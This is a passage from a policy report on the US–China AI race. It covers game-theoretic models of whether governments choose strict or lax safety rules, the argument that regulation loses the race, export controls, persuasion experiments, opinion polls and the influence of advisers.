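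Later models qualify the finding about information. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, and harder when they learn that they are close. So a government that learns a rival is only months behind has a new reason to loosen its rules, even though the technology is no safer.

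Openness can also mean sharing the technology itself. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) found that if companies all published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace they would choose together, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. But real companies publish late and keep some research private. Their published work also reaches foreign rivals, so openness is an unattractive remedy for a government that fears such a rival.

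### An example with two governments

Governments tend to choose between broad policies rather than fine degrees of safety, so a simpler game describes their choice better. Its numbers are only illustrative.

Two equally capable governments each choose strict or lax AI rules. As before, winning safely is worth 1, a safe win by the rival is worth 1 − *e*, and a catastrophe is worth 0. A strict winner is always safe, but a lax winner causes a catastrophe with probability *r*. A lax government beats a strict one with probability *q*, and governments with the same policy are equally likely to win. The table shows one government's expected payoff when *r* is 0.2 and *q* is 0.8.

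| Its own rules | The rival's rules | Expected payoff | If *e* = 1 | If *e* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 1 − *e*/2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Lax | Strict | *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*) | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Strict | Lax | (1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *r*)(1 − *e*) | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Lax | Lax | (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*/2) | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Both governments being strict is an equilibrium if neither gains by going lax alone, which means that the first payoff in the table is at least as large as the second. Most of the terms cancel, leaving *qr* ≥ *e*(*q* − ½), or

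*r* ≥ *e*(*q* − ½) / *q*.

Both being lax is an equilibrium if the fourth payoff is at least as large as the third. That simplifies to

*r* ≤ *e*(*q* − ½) / (1 − *q* + *e*(*q* − ½)).

With *q* = 0.8 and *e* = 1, a government goes lax if it puts the risk below 37.5% and stays strict if it puts the risk above 60%, whatever its rival does. Between those thresholds, each government does best by copying the other. With *e* = 0.4, the thresholds fall to 15% and 37.5%.

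So a leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% will race if *e* = 1. If both leaders reason this way, each gets 0.40 instead of the 0.50 they would get if both stayed strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each leader does better by racing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off. If *e* = 0.4, a leader with the same estimate of the risk may stay strict, but only if they expect the rival to do the same. The gain from staying strict is also small, at 0.80 against 0.76, so even a slight suspicion that the rival will race is enough to make racing the better choice.

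### What persuasion changes

In this example, an argument can sway a leader by changing *r*, *e*, *q* or the leader's expectations about the rival. Scientists who warn about loss of control raise *r*. Officials who warn about what China would do with superintelligence raise *e*. Companies that say safety rules slow them down raise *q*, whether or not they are right. A company can therefore argue for deregulation without disputing the danger.

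The leader in the earlier example puts *r* at 20% and *e* at 1. An adviser could make strict rules on both sides stable by raising the leader's estimate of *r* to 37.5%, lowering *e* to about 0.53, or lowering *q* from 0.8 to 0.625. The argument about *q* may be the easiest to win with evidence, because officials can measure what a rule costs developers but not the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened.

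If *q* = ½, strict rules don't slow a government down, and both thresholds are zero. Mutual strictness is then always an equilibrium, and any risk rules out mutual laxity. If a strict government is certain to lose to a lax one, mutual laxity is an equilibrium however high the risk, because a government that switched to strict rules would only replace a catastrophe it caused with one its rival caused. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar outcome, in which players race however large the catastrophe is.

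Real arguments often change more than one of these beliefs. Aschenbrenner argued that if Washington and Beijing both took AGI seriously enough to worry about safety, both would also see that economic and military dominance was at stake. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes this passage to dispute it. In the example, suppose a briefing on the power of AI raises a leader's estimate of *r* from 20% to 35%, but also raises *e* from 0.4 to 1. Before the briefing, the leader might have stayed strict. Afterwards, the leader is much more frightened of AI but will deregulate, because 35% is below the new threshold of 37.5%.

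Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from a similar premise but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing to build it is extremely dangerous because it makes great-power war and loss of control more likely. In the terms of the example, they expect *r* to rise enough to outweigh the rise in *e*. Much of the disagreement between people who want to race and people who want to cooperate is about which of the two rises more.

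### How bad losing is compared with catastrophe

Setting *e* at 1 is a strong assumption, because it treats a rival's safe superintelligence as no better than a catastrophe that could kill everyone. A leader who believes that extinction is literally possible should probably choose a much lower number. Nancy Mace's claim that other risks would look tame next to falling behind China implies an *e* above 1, which Armstrong and colleagues excluded from their model.

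The severity of a catastrophe is central to the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Two states each race or pause, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control. For evenly matched states, the model's thresholds for a stable mutual pause and for pausing alone reduce to the ones in the example. If the winner takes everything and a lead in capability predicts fairly reliably who wins, a mutual pause is stable once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But a state should pause while its rival races only if a catastrophe is at least about 8.9 times as bad.

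They also looked at unequal rivals, which the two-government example leaves out. In some of those cases, the leading state pauses because it expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a small chance to overtake. A leading government therefore can't assume that its restraint will lead a rival to hold back. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that if the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the state behind is not very capable, that state won't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

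Roussel and colleagues think that states increasingly see loss of control as harmful, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence includes expert statements, Biden's 2023 order and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. But Trump had revoked Biden's order more than a year before their paper came out. Experts can become more alarmed while their government loosens its rules, which is hard to explain with a model that treats the state as a single decision-maker. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a pause.

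In several of these models, the AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), compares the expected gain from accelerating alone with the shared cost of a riskier AGI. Both countries accelerate if the gain is larger. If the cost is larger, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable. Persuading both leaders of the danger therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

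The LessWrong post gives a threshold for a stable mutual pause that doesn't depend on how bad losing would be. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the pause is stable once the chance of doom reaches 50%. If doom is nine times as bad, 10% is enough. The post assumes that nobody builds superintelligence during a pause, so a country that trusts its rival to stop has no reason to fear losing, whereas in the two-government example strict rules make the race safer but one side still wins. A complete halt could therefore be easier to keep than matching safety rules, provided that leaders value the world as it is nearly as much as they value victory. Each side would still have to trust the other to stop.

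### Governments are not single players

In all of these models, each country has one set of beliefs and one goal. In practice, a president, a legislature and several ministries pursue different goals. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a party trying to win the next US election may favour policies that conflict with the country's long-term interest. A president who expects voters to punish them next year for losing the lead, and expects any catastrophe to come after their term, will act as if *e* is high and *r* is low, whatever the scientists say.

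The two governments may also disagree about the risk, and one sceptical government can be enough to make a worried one deregulate. Abraham and colleagues leave this possibility for future work. In the example with *q* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.4, suppose one leader puts *r* at 10% and the other puts it at 30%. The sceptic chooses lax rules whatever the other does. The worried leader would have stayed strict against a like-minded rival, but now does better by choosing lax rules too.

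Most of the racing is between companies rather than governments. In Gan's model of competing labs, each lab gains from reaching advanced AI early but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. In one scenario, three labs take AI from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, they get there in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on the computing power they use for capability research stretches this to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. The inputs come largely from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the size of the difference is only illustrative.

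A lab that adopts the slower pace alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had signed a petition that acknowledged no lab could slow down alone and called for an international framework to pace development. Competition between domestic companies is thus a reason for a government to regulate, since it can bind all of them at once, but it cannot bind foreign competitors.

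A rival country can make some domestic safety rules backfire. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country with a rival six months behind. In the model, a monthly cap on risk at home lowered the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raised the chance for the world as a whole, because it slowed the leader late in the race, when the rival could catch up with very powerful systems of its own. A government could therefore oppose that rule because it takes the danger seriously. But the leader still has some room for caution in the same model. The rival gets about 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader, so if the leader stopped completely, the rival would need 12 months to close the six-month gap.

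### Repeated choices

The games described so far have one round, but governments can revise their rules every year. In a repeated game, a country may refrain from deregulating because it expects its rival to retaliate in the next round. The threat of retaliation can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, as long as nobody knows which round will be the last and the players care enough about the future.

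Abraham and colleagues point out that this logic is weaker for AGI because its arrival ends the game. In their model, each round has a probability *p* that nobody develops AGI, and countries earn interim benefits from ordinary AI until somebody does. Cooperation is easier to sustain when *p* is high, because those benefits and the threat of retaliation then matter a lot. If *p* is low, one successful sprint to AGI could decide the outcome. A leader who becomes convinced that AGI is close therefore has less reason to cooperate, even if the same evidence makes AGI look more dangerous.

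*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. A firm that gets too far ahead of safety research exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk both are possible, and at high risk only restraint is. The two-government example has the same three zones, and here the firms restrain themselves purely to protect their profits. Faster safety research widens the range in which restraint works. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

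### What verification can do

Verification means checking that a rival is keeping to an agreement. Abraham and colleagues found that in every version of their game, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. Inspections can change that belief. In the two-government example, inspections matter most between the two thresholds, where a worried leader will match whatever the rival does. Below the lower threshold, proof that the rival is strict doesn't help, because the leader still does better with lax rules, so an agreement also needs a penalty for cheating.

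This seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, but the teams in their model learn how capable their rivals are, whereas verification shows what rivals are choosing to do. Real inspections would probably reveal both. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a cheat can build a larger lead before anyone responds. So openness about capabilities can help when players can react to what they learn.

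In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, each country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1 from an open race. If a country catches its rival cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up racing. A 32% chance of timely detection is then enough to deter cheating, because cheating yields less on average than restraint. But a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of not being caught in time, which a security official might find hard to accept.

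Checking also becomes harder as a pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. In Gan's example, the trailing country needs 12 months to reach the leader's level if it starts when the pause begins, but only 5.7 months if it starts two years later. With less time to react, the countries need more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that limit to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. The payoffs are invented, so these dates are not forecasts. Racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, so even with inspectors, each country still has reason to race if it expects the other to.

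Governments also need some trust in each other before they will let inspectors in. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that the United States and China start by telling each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. That could lay the groundwork for inspections and help each government judge whether the other is close to building something catastrophic. But it could also show evenly matched rivals how close they are, and Armstrong and colleagues expected teams to take the most risks in that situation.

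## The argument that safety rules would lose the race with China

When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he argued that to beat China, the United States should "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." His argument has four premises: the United States and China are in a race, safety rules slow down the country that adopts them, losing would be worse than the dangers of moving too fast, and China won't hold back if the United States does. A politician who accepts all four can believe warnings about AI's dangers and still vote against a rule requiring safety tests.

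In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that the national security gained from each extra month of speed outweighs any risk that early rules could remove, so a country should "win first, tidy up later". Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that there is a race, but concludes that dropping the rules doesn't make a country safer. If every government reasons as Cruz does, each gives up its safeguards to get ahead, and all of them are exposed to the dangerous systems that result.

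This argument is the prisoner's dilemma from the two-government example in ordinary language. The premise that rules slow a country down corresponds to a high *q*, and the premise that losing is worse corresponds to a high *e*.

### Whether there is a race

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and in April 2025 he urged officials to master high-end chips. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that it matters which countries lead in AI, because Anthropic expects AI to soon become powerful enough to help governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and to change the balance of power between countries.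 Anthropic thinks democracies have only a limited time to secure their lead.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, rejected much of this story in his 2025 paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction". The fiction is that both governments are sprinting towards a system that would give the winner permanent dominance. In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argued that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. They thought the real race was between American companies, which used "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify it. Chan similarly told the House committee on China that Chinese policymakers are "running several different AI races" and are more interested in things like efficiency than in AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh's greater worry is that the story could come true, because China may start sprinting if it sees America doing so.

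Both camps accept that the United States and China are competing, but they disagree about the kind of race. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call competition between the two countries inevitable for now. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, also calls the competition real but questions whether it is a decisive race for AGI. If the countries are competing over decades to put AI to use in factories and hospitals, a safety test that delays a model by two months makes very little difference. A two-month delay could decide the outcome only if one particular system will settle the contest.

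Anthropic thinks the decisive period in the AI race with China is close. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* objects that in January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and that the company has now moved the date to 2028. The later forecast may still turn out right, but if the date keeps moving, waiting until the race is over to introduce new rules could delay them for a long time.

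People who believe in the race can accept that China isn't rushing to build AGI today. Its leaders could still change course once they see AGI coming, as Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted they would. This worry is reasonable, but it is a reason to watch what China does as well as to speed up.

### What rules cost developers

Safety rules can slow a company by taking staff away from improving models to write compliance reports, making finished models wait for approval, and driving investors to countries with fewer rules. Regulation in other industries has sometimes been very expensive. According to research that Abiri cites, the Dodd-Frank Act, which the United States passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hurt small banks most.

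Even a short delay would matter if the American lead is small. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported that David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through overregulation.

Abiri replies that well-designed rules often make companies faster, but much of his evidence supports something narrower:

- The median time that US regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months in recent years. This shows that a regulator with money and deadlines works faster than one without them. A company that faced no review would not have to wait at all.
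- Britain's financial regulator let firms try out new products under supervision, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. Firms that completed the tests successfully then attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. They were probably better firms to begin with, so this is partly a selection effect.
- IBM reported that data-provenance standards cut the time it needed to clear outside data for use by 58%. These were standards IBM chose to adopt, and no law required them.
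- In a survey of institutional investors, 57% named regulatory clarity as the main driver of growth. The survey was about digital assets, though, and not about AI.

Cruz warned about "European-style regulations", and Abiri's better evidence concerns Europe. It comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who accepts that digital regulation has real costs, especially for small firms. But she thinks Europe lags in technology far more because of its shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. If she is right, the United States could copy some European rules without its technology industry falling behind as Europe's has.

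China's own rules provide evidence for both sides of this argument. Since 2023, companies there have needed a security assessment before they offer a generative AI service to the public. Regulators held back ERNIE Bot, the search company Baidu's chatbot, for about six months while they completed one. The case supports Abiri's point that Chinese developers face rules too, but it also shows that a licensing rule can cause a delay as long as Sacks's estimate of the American lead. The delay seems to have happened mostly because Baidu went first, since Abiri adds that most leading Chinese models were approved within weeks once the paperwork was standard.

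How much rules slow a country therefore depends on which rules it adopts. Biden's reporting duty let a company release its model while the government read the test results, so it can't have caused much delay. A new licensing office with too few staff could easily delay a release by months. Abiri's cases come mostly from banking, drugs and cars, and they don't show how many weeks a testing rule would delay a frontier developer. A government would need that number to weigh such a rule against a lead of six to nine months.

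### What winning would be worth

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay against safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global dominance". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lays out the reasoning behind such fears and calls it the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI systems can do most AI research, the country with the best systems will improve them the fastest, so a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader can then use AI to develop cyberweapons that stop an enemy from retaliating, or missile defences that make nuclear deterrence useless. It could then disarm its rivals with little loss to itself and stay ahead permanently. A country that lost its lead because of a safety rule could therefore lose its independence.

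Abiri answers that leads in AI don't last. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Advances spread because researchers change jobs and publish their methods, and many companies release their models openly. A government that drops its safety rules therefore accepts lasting risks for an advantage that may disappear within months.

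These figures are less damaging to the dominance doctrine than they look. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap between the two countries fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, but a gap also shrinks when both sides approach full marks. More importantly, the figures come from a time when people did most AI research. Believers in the doctrine expect countries to stay close until AI takes over the research, and the gap to widen after that. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and his co-authors think the early stages of this may already be visible, given how much AI engineering coding agents now do.

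The doctrine's bigger weakness is its assumption that whoever builds superintelligence will be able to control it. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect similarly fast progress but think that nobody will have learned to control such systems in time. If they are right, whoever wins the race will lose control of the system they built, with catastrophic results.

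Rendall and his co-authors add two dangers that would exist even if AI were easy to control. The United States could lose the race it had encouraged. And a country that feared its rival was about to disarm it might attack first in a crisis, even if the fear was mistaken. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, because a threatened country could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, war would be less likely, but winning the race would also be less valuable.

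Treating losing the race to China as worse than moving too fast makes sense if you are confident that AI will soon be decisive and that its makers can control it. But many of the people surest that AI will be decisive are also the most worried about control. In July 2023 Amodei warned Congress of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two to three years, and in the same testimony argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

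### Whether China would hold back

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks wrote that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", and that China "obviously" would not.

If China will race whatever the United States does, the United States can't be blamed for provoking it and has little to gain from diplomacy. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an online essay, notes that advocates of racing usually rely on the claim that China will race anyway, and seldom argue that racing would be worthwhile even if it caused China to race. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) offers some evidence for this claim, writing that China has long taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop other countries from enforcing the parts it dislikes.

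Chinese developers already needed a security assessment, so Sacks was wrong if he meant that China had no rules. But those rules focus heavily on political content, and they apply more to what companies offer the public than to what companies build. Officials loosened them before they took effect by dropping the draft's blanket licensing requirement. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks this leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The rules are therefore not evidence that China would slow frontier AI for the sake of safety.

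China's record on trade deals doesn't settle whether it would keep an AI agreement. A country that cheats on a trade deal profits at its partner's expense, but a country that secretly races to build an AI system it can't control also endangers itself. China's compliance would depend on whether its leaders fear that danger and on how good the inspections are.

American policy may also affect what China does. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that if the United States acts on the belief that China won't restrain its AI development, it could make such restraint less likely.

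### How the argument spread after 2017

The race argument is older than the debate about frontier models. Yi-Ling Liu writes in Transformer that American fears of losing an AI race began with China's 2017 plan. That same year, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch.

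In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". According to his notes for the hearing, breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. He was making much the same argument against rules on privacy and market power, at a time when hardly anyone in Congress was discussing AI catastrophes.

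In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, instead used the race with China to argue that the government should do more. It warned that the United States was not sufficiently prepared to compete, and recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds that industry witnesses and senators in the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 often contrasted American values with a Chinese model of state control. One speaker cautioned "against adopting regulations that China has put in place". So opponents of regulation could cite China both as a country with too many rules and as a competitor that would win because it lacked them.

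By March 2025 OpenAI was using the race with China to argue for almost everything it wanted. In its submission on the AI Action Plan, it mentioned China more than 30 times and warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It wanted more data centres, looser copyright rules on training data, and relief from state laws, which it proposed to replace with a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google also asked Washington to preempt state laws on frontier models. Even Anthropic, which presents itself as the cautious company, asked the government to remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment".

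At Cruz's hearing that May, Senator Maria Cantwell agreed that "we want to win against China", but less than two months later she co-sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium on state AI laws. Senators could evidently see AI as a race with China without accepting that winning required deregulation. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had used the idea of a race to argue for American legislation, warning that China could otherwise "set the rules of the game for AI".

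The argument was still in use in 2026. Sacks repeated it in June, after leaving the White House. In August, eight years after his Senate testimony, Zuckerberg called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

Liu based her history on "When the chips are down", a then-forthcoming paper she wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, dated 28 April 2026. The paper, whose subtitle calls technology actors "power brokers" in the US–China race, traces how the industry used the race to seek export controls and military partnerships as well as lighter regulation. Some of those who told the story of a race stood to profit from it, which the report discusses under lobbying. But a company can profit from a true claim, so its motives don't show whether the claim is true.

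### The same race and stricter export rules

A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. Someone who wants their country to win the race can therefore support very strict rules if those rules restrict the rival.

The United States imposed chip controls in October 2022 and added restrictions in 2023 and 2024, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts. Biden's officials then wrote a "diffusion rule" that would have limited access to American AI technology in countries around the world. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the policy of those years as clearing the way for industry at home while holding back adversaries through chip controls.

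Trump's officials spoke of the same race but loosened parts of these controls. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule before companies had to comply with it. In January 2026 it stopped refusing exports of H200-class chips to China by default and began to consider eligible buyers case by case. Yet the AI Action Plan, published between these two decisions, had called for stronger enforcement of chip controls.

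People who agree about the race can still disagree about selling chips to China. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) describes a summit at which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay controlled, but wanted to spread American technology around the world. Each view suits the speaker's business, since AMD sells chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that want to buy them.

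Nobody is sure how well the export controls work. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the American rules. Abiri takes this as a sign that clever engineering can make up for weaker hardware. Supporters of the controls could reply that the H800 was still a powerful chip, and that stricter limits would have hurt more. In either case, a leader who accepts the race framing still has to work out which policy would win the race.

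### Experiments on persuasion

The soundness of the race argument doesn't determine whether it persuades people. Two experiments offer some evidence on its persuasiveness, although neither tested the full argument.

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Each message emphasised either economic and technological competition or ethics, and contained a story, expert information or only some background about the think tank. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. They then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

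Legislators engaged equally with the two frames. Compared with the plain background message, stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information by 28%. These are relative increases, not percentage points, and they are close enough that Schiff and Schiff treat stories and expertise as equally effective. Schiff and Schiff also report that the frames did equally well in both parties. Legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond, which fits the idea that people are easiest to reach before they have settled views.

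This is good evidence that arguments about competition are not especially effective at getting state legislators' attention. It is weaker evidence about whether those arguments persuade them, because a legislator can click on a link without changing their vote. The emails about competition did not ask anyone to oppose a safety rule, and the emails about ethics did not discuss losing control of AI. The study also took place a year before ChatGPT was released, and state legislators aren't responsible for national defence.

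Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments about an AI arms race on the American public in a survey published in 2019. As they describe in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all respondents first read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk that the race would lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

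On average, respondents weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, "even if doing so may exacerbate the AI arms race", and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.’s advantages". Only the article with Musk's warning clearly changed their views, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%, while the appeal to stay ahead of China had little effect.

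That result may make the case for cooperation look stronger than it is, because the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore couldn't isolate the effect of the race idea, only the effect of adding a nationalist message once people had heard about a race. The Hawking article contained the same warning as the Musk one but didn't have the same effect, so the messenger or the wording may have mattered as much as the argument. The study also predates ChatGPT, so it is better treated as historical evidence than as a guide to current opinion.

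### Polls that set safety against leading China

Poll results on whether Americans want to win the race or want safety rules seem to conflict, mostly because the poll questions differ.

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) both asked how important it is for the United States to lead, without mentioning any trade-off. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reported a Change Research poll that made respondents choose between rules and U.S. leadership. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also made respondents choose, but between different ways of governing AI.

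| Poll | Who was behind it | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 adults | RAND, using operating income and philanthropic gifts | How important US leadership is, from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest") | 72% gave 6 or more, and 37% gave 10 |
| Change Research, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | The polling firm itself | Stricter rules, "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China", or not | A majority chose stricter rules |
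| AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | The institute itself | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% chose standards, and 8% no regulation |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026, 3,488 adults | Pew itself | How important it is for the US to be "the world’s leader" in developing AI | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |

RAND concluded that the public gave a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest America must win. Pew's figures suggest much weaker support, but this may largely be because the polls used different response scales. RAND's 72% includes people who gave a 6, which is barely above the midpoint. If only those who gave 9 or 10 count as strong supporters, the share is about 45%, close to Pew's 43%. That cut-off is arbitrary and the polls were more than a year apart, but their results don't clearly contradict each other.

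Neither poll shows that Americans would give up safety to stay ahead, because neither included that question. When Change Research asked it, most voters preferred safety rules, and more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. People can easily want both safety rules and a lead over China when they don't have to choose, and the firm had found in March 2025 that most voters wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

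Change Research's question may still have made it too easy for voters to choose safety rules. The risk it described was "potentially ceding the lead", which sounds milder than the Chinese military dominance that supporters of racing warn about. The question also assumed that the United States was ahead, so voters who thought China already led would see no lead to give up by choosing rules. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, and only 12% thought the United States was.

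Support for AI restrictions in the AI Policy Institute's results depended heavily on the alternative offered. Voters preferred a ban on more powerful systems to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% wanted the ban when the alternative was mandatory standards. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI rules to data centres with safeguards. Support for oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question, so its popularity doesn't depend on a single wording. But the "no regulation" option is more extreme than what most opponents of strict rules propose. Voters preferred mandatory review to voluntary government review, which is closer to Trump's policy, by a smaller margin of 65% to 22%.

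Sponsors can also choose which answers to compare. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported on a poll done for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants to protect artists' work from AI. More respondents supported guardrails and copyright protection than said it was important for America to lead China in technology. But respondents could support all of these, so the ranking doesn't show which they would give up if they had to choose.

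### What nobody has tested on national leaders

None of these experiments and polls studied the people who decide national policy. The evidence that the race argument works on them is mostly testimony from people who use it or watch others use it. Responsible Statecraft reports Andreessen saying that policymakers in Washington start out favouring AI regulation but change their position when he brings up China. He invests in AI companies, though, and politicians may tell a powerful investor what he wants to hear. In the same article, Hashim more carefully inferred that experienced lobbyists wouldn't keep talking about China unless they saw it working. But the lobbyists could be mistaken, and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium shows that the argument can fail completely.

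A better test would resemble Schiff and Schiff's, but with congressional offices or ministries facing a real decision. Researchers could give some offices the argument about China, some a warning about loss of control, and some both, then record whether they backed a particular AI testing bill. They could also test the argument's premises separately. An official who learns that a rule would delay a model by three weeks might support it while still believing that there is a race and that China won't hold back. Another might change position only on evidence that China would accept inspections. Without such a test, it is hard to tell whether the race argument changes leaders' minds or helps them justify what they already wanted to do.

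## Advisers, money and lobbying

Presidents and legislators learn most of what they know about AI from advisers, from the think tanks that write for those advisers, and from companies and donors who ask for meetings. Very different people filled these roles under Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

### How an opinion reaches a decision maker

Appointments are the most direct channel, because officials draft documents and attend meetings that outsiders can only try to influence. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan as key architects of Trump's AI agenda. By June 2026 Sacks had stepped back, Krishnan was preparing to leave, and influence with Trump on AI was moving to a wider group that included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

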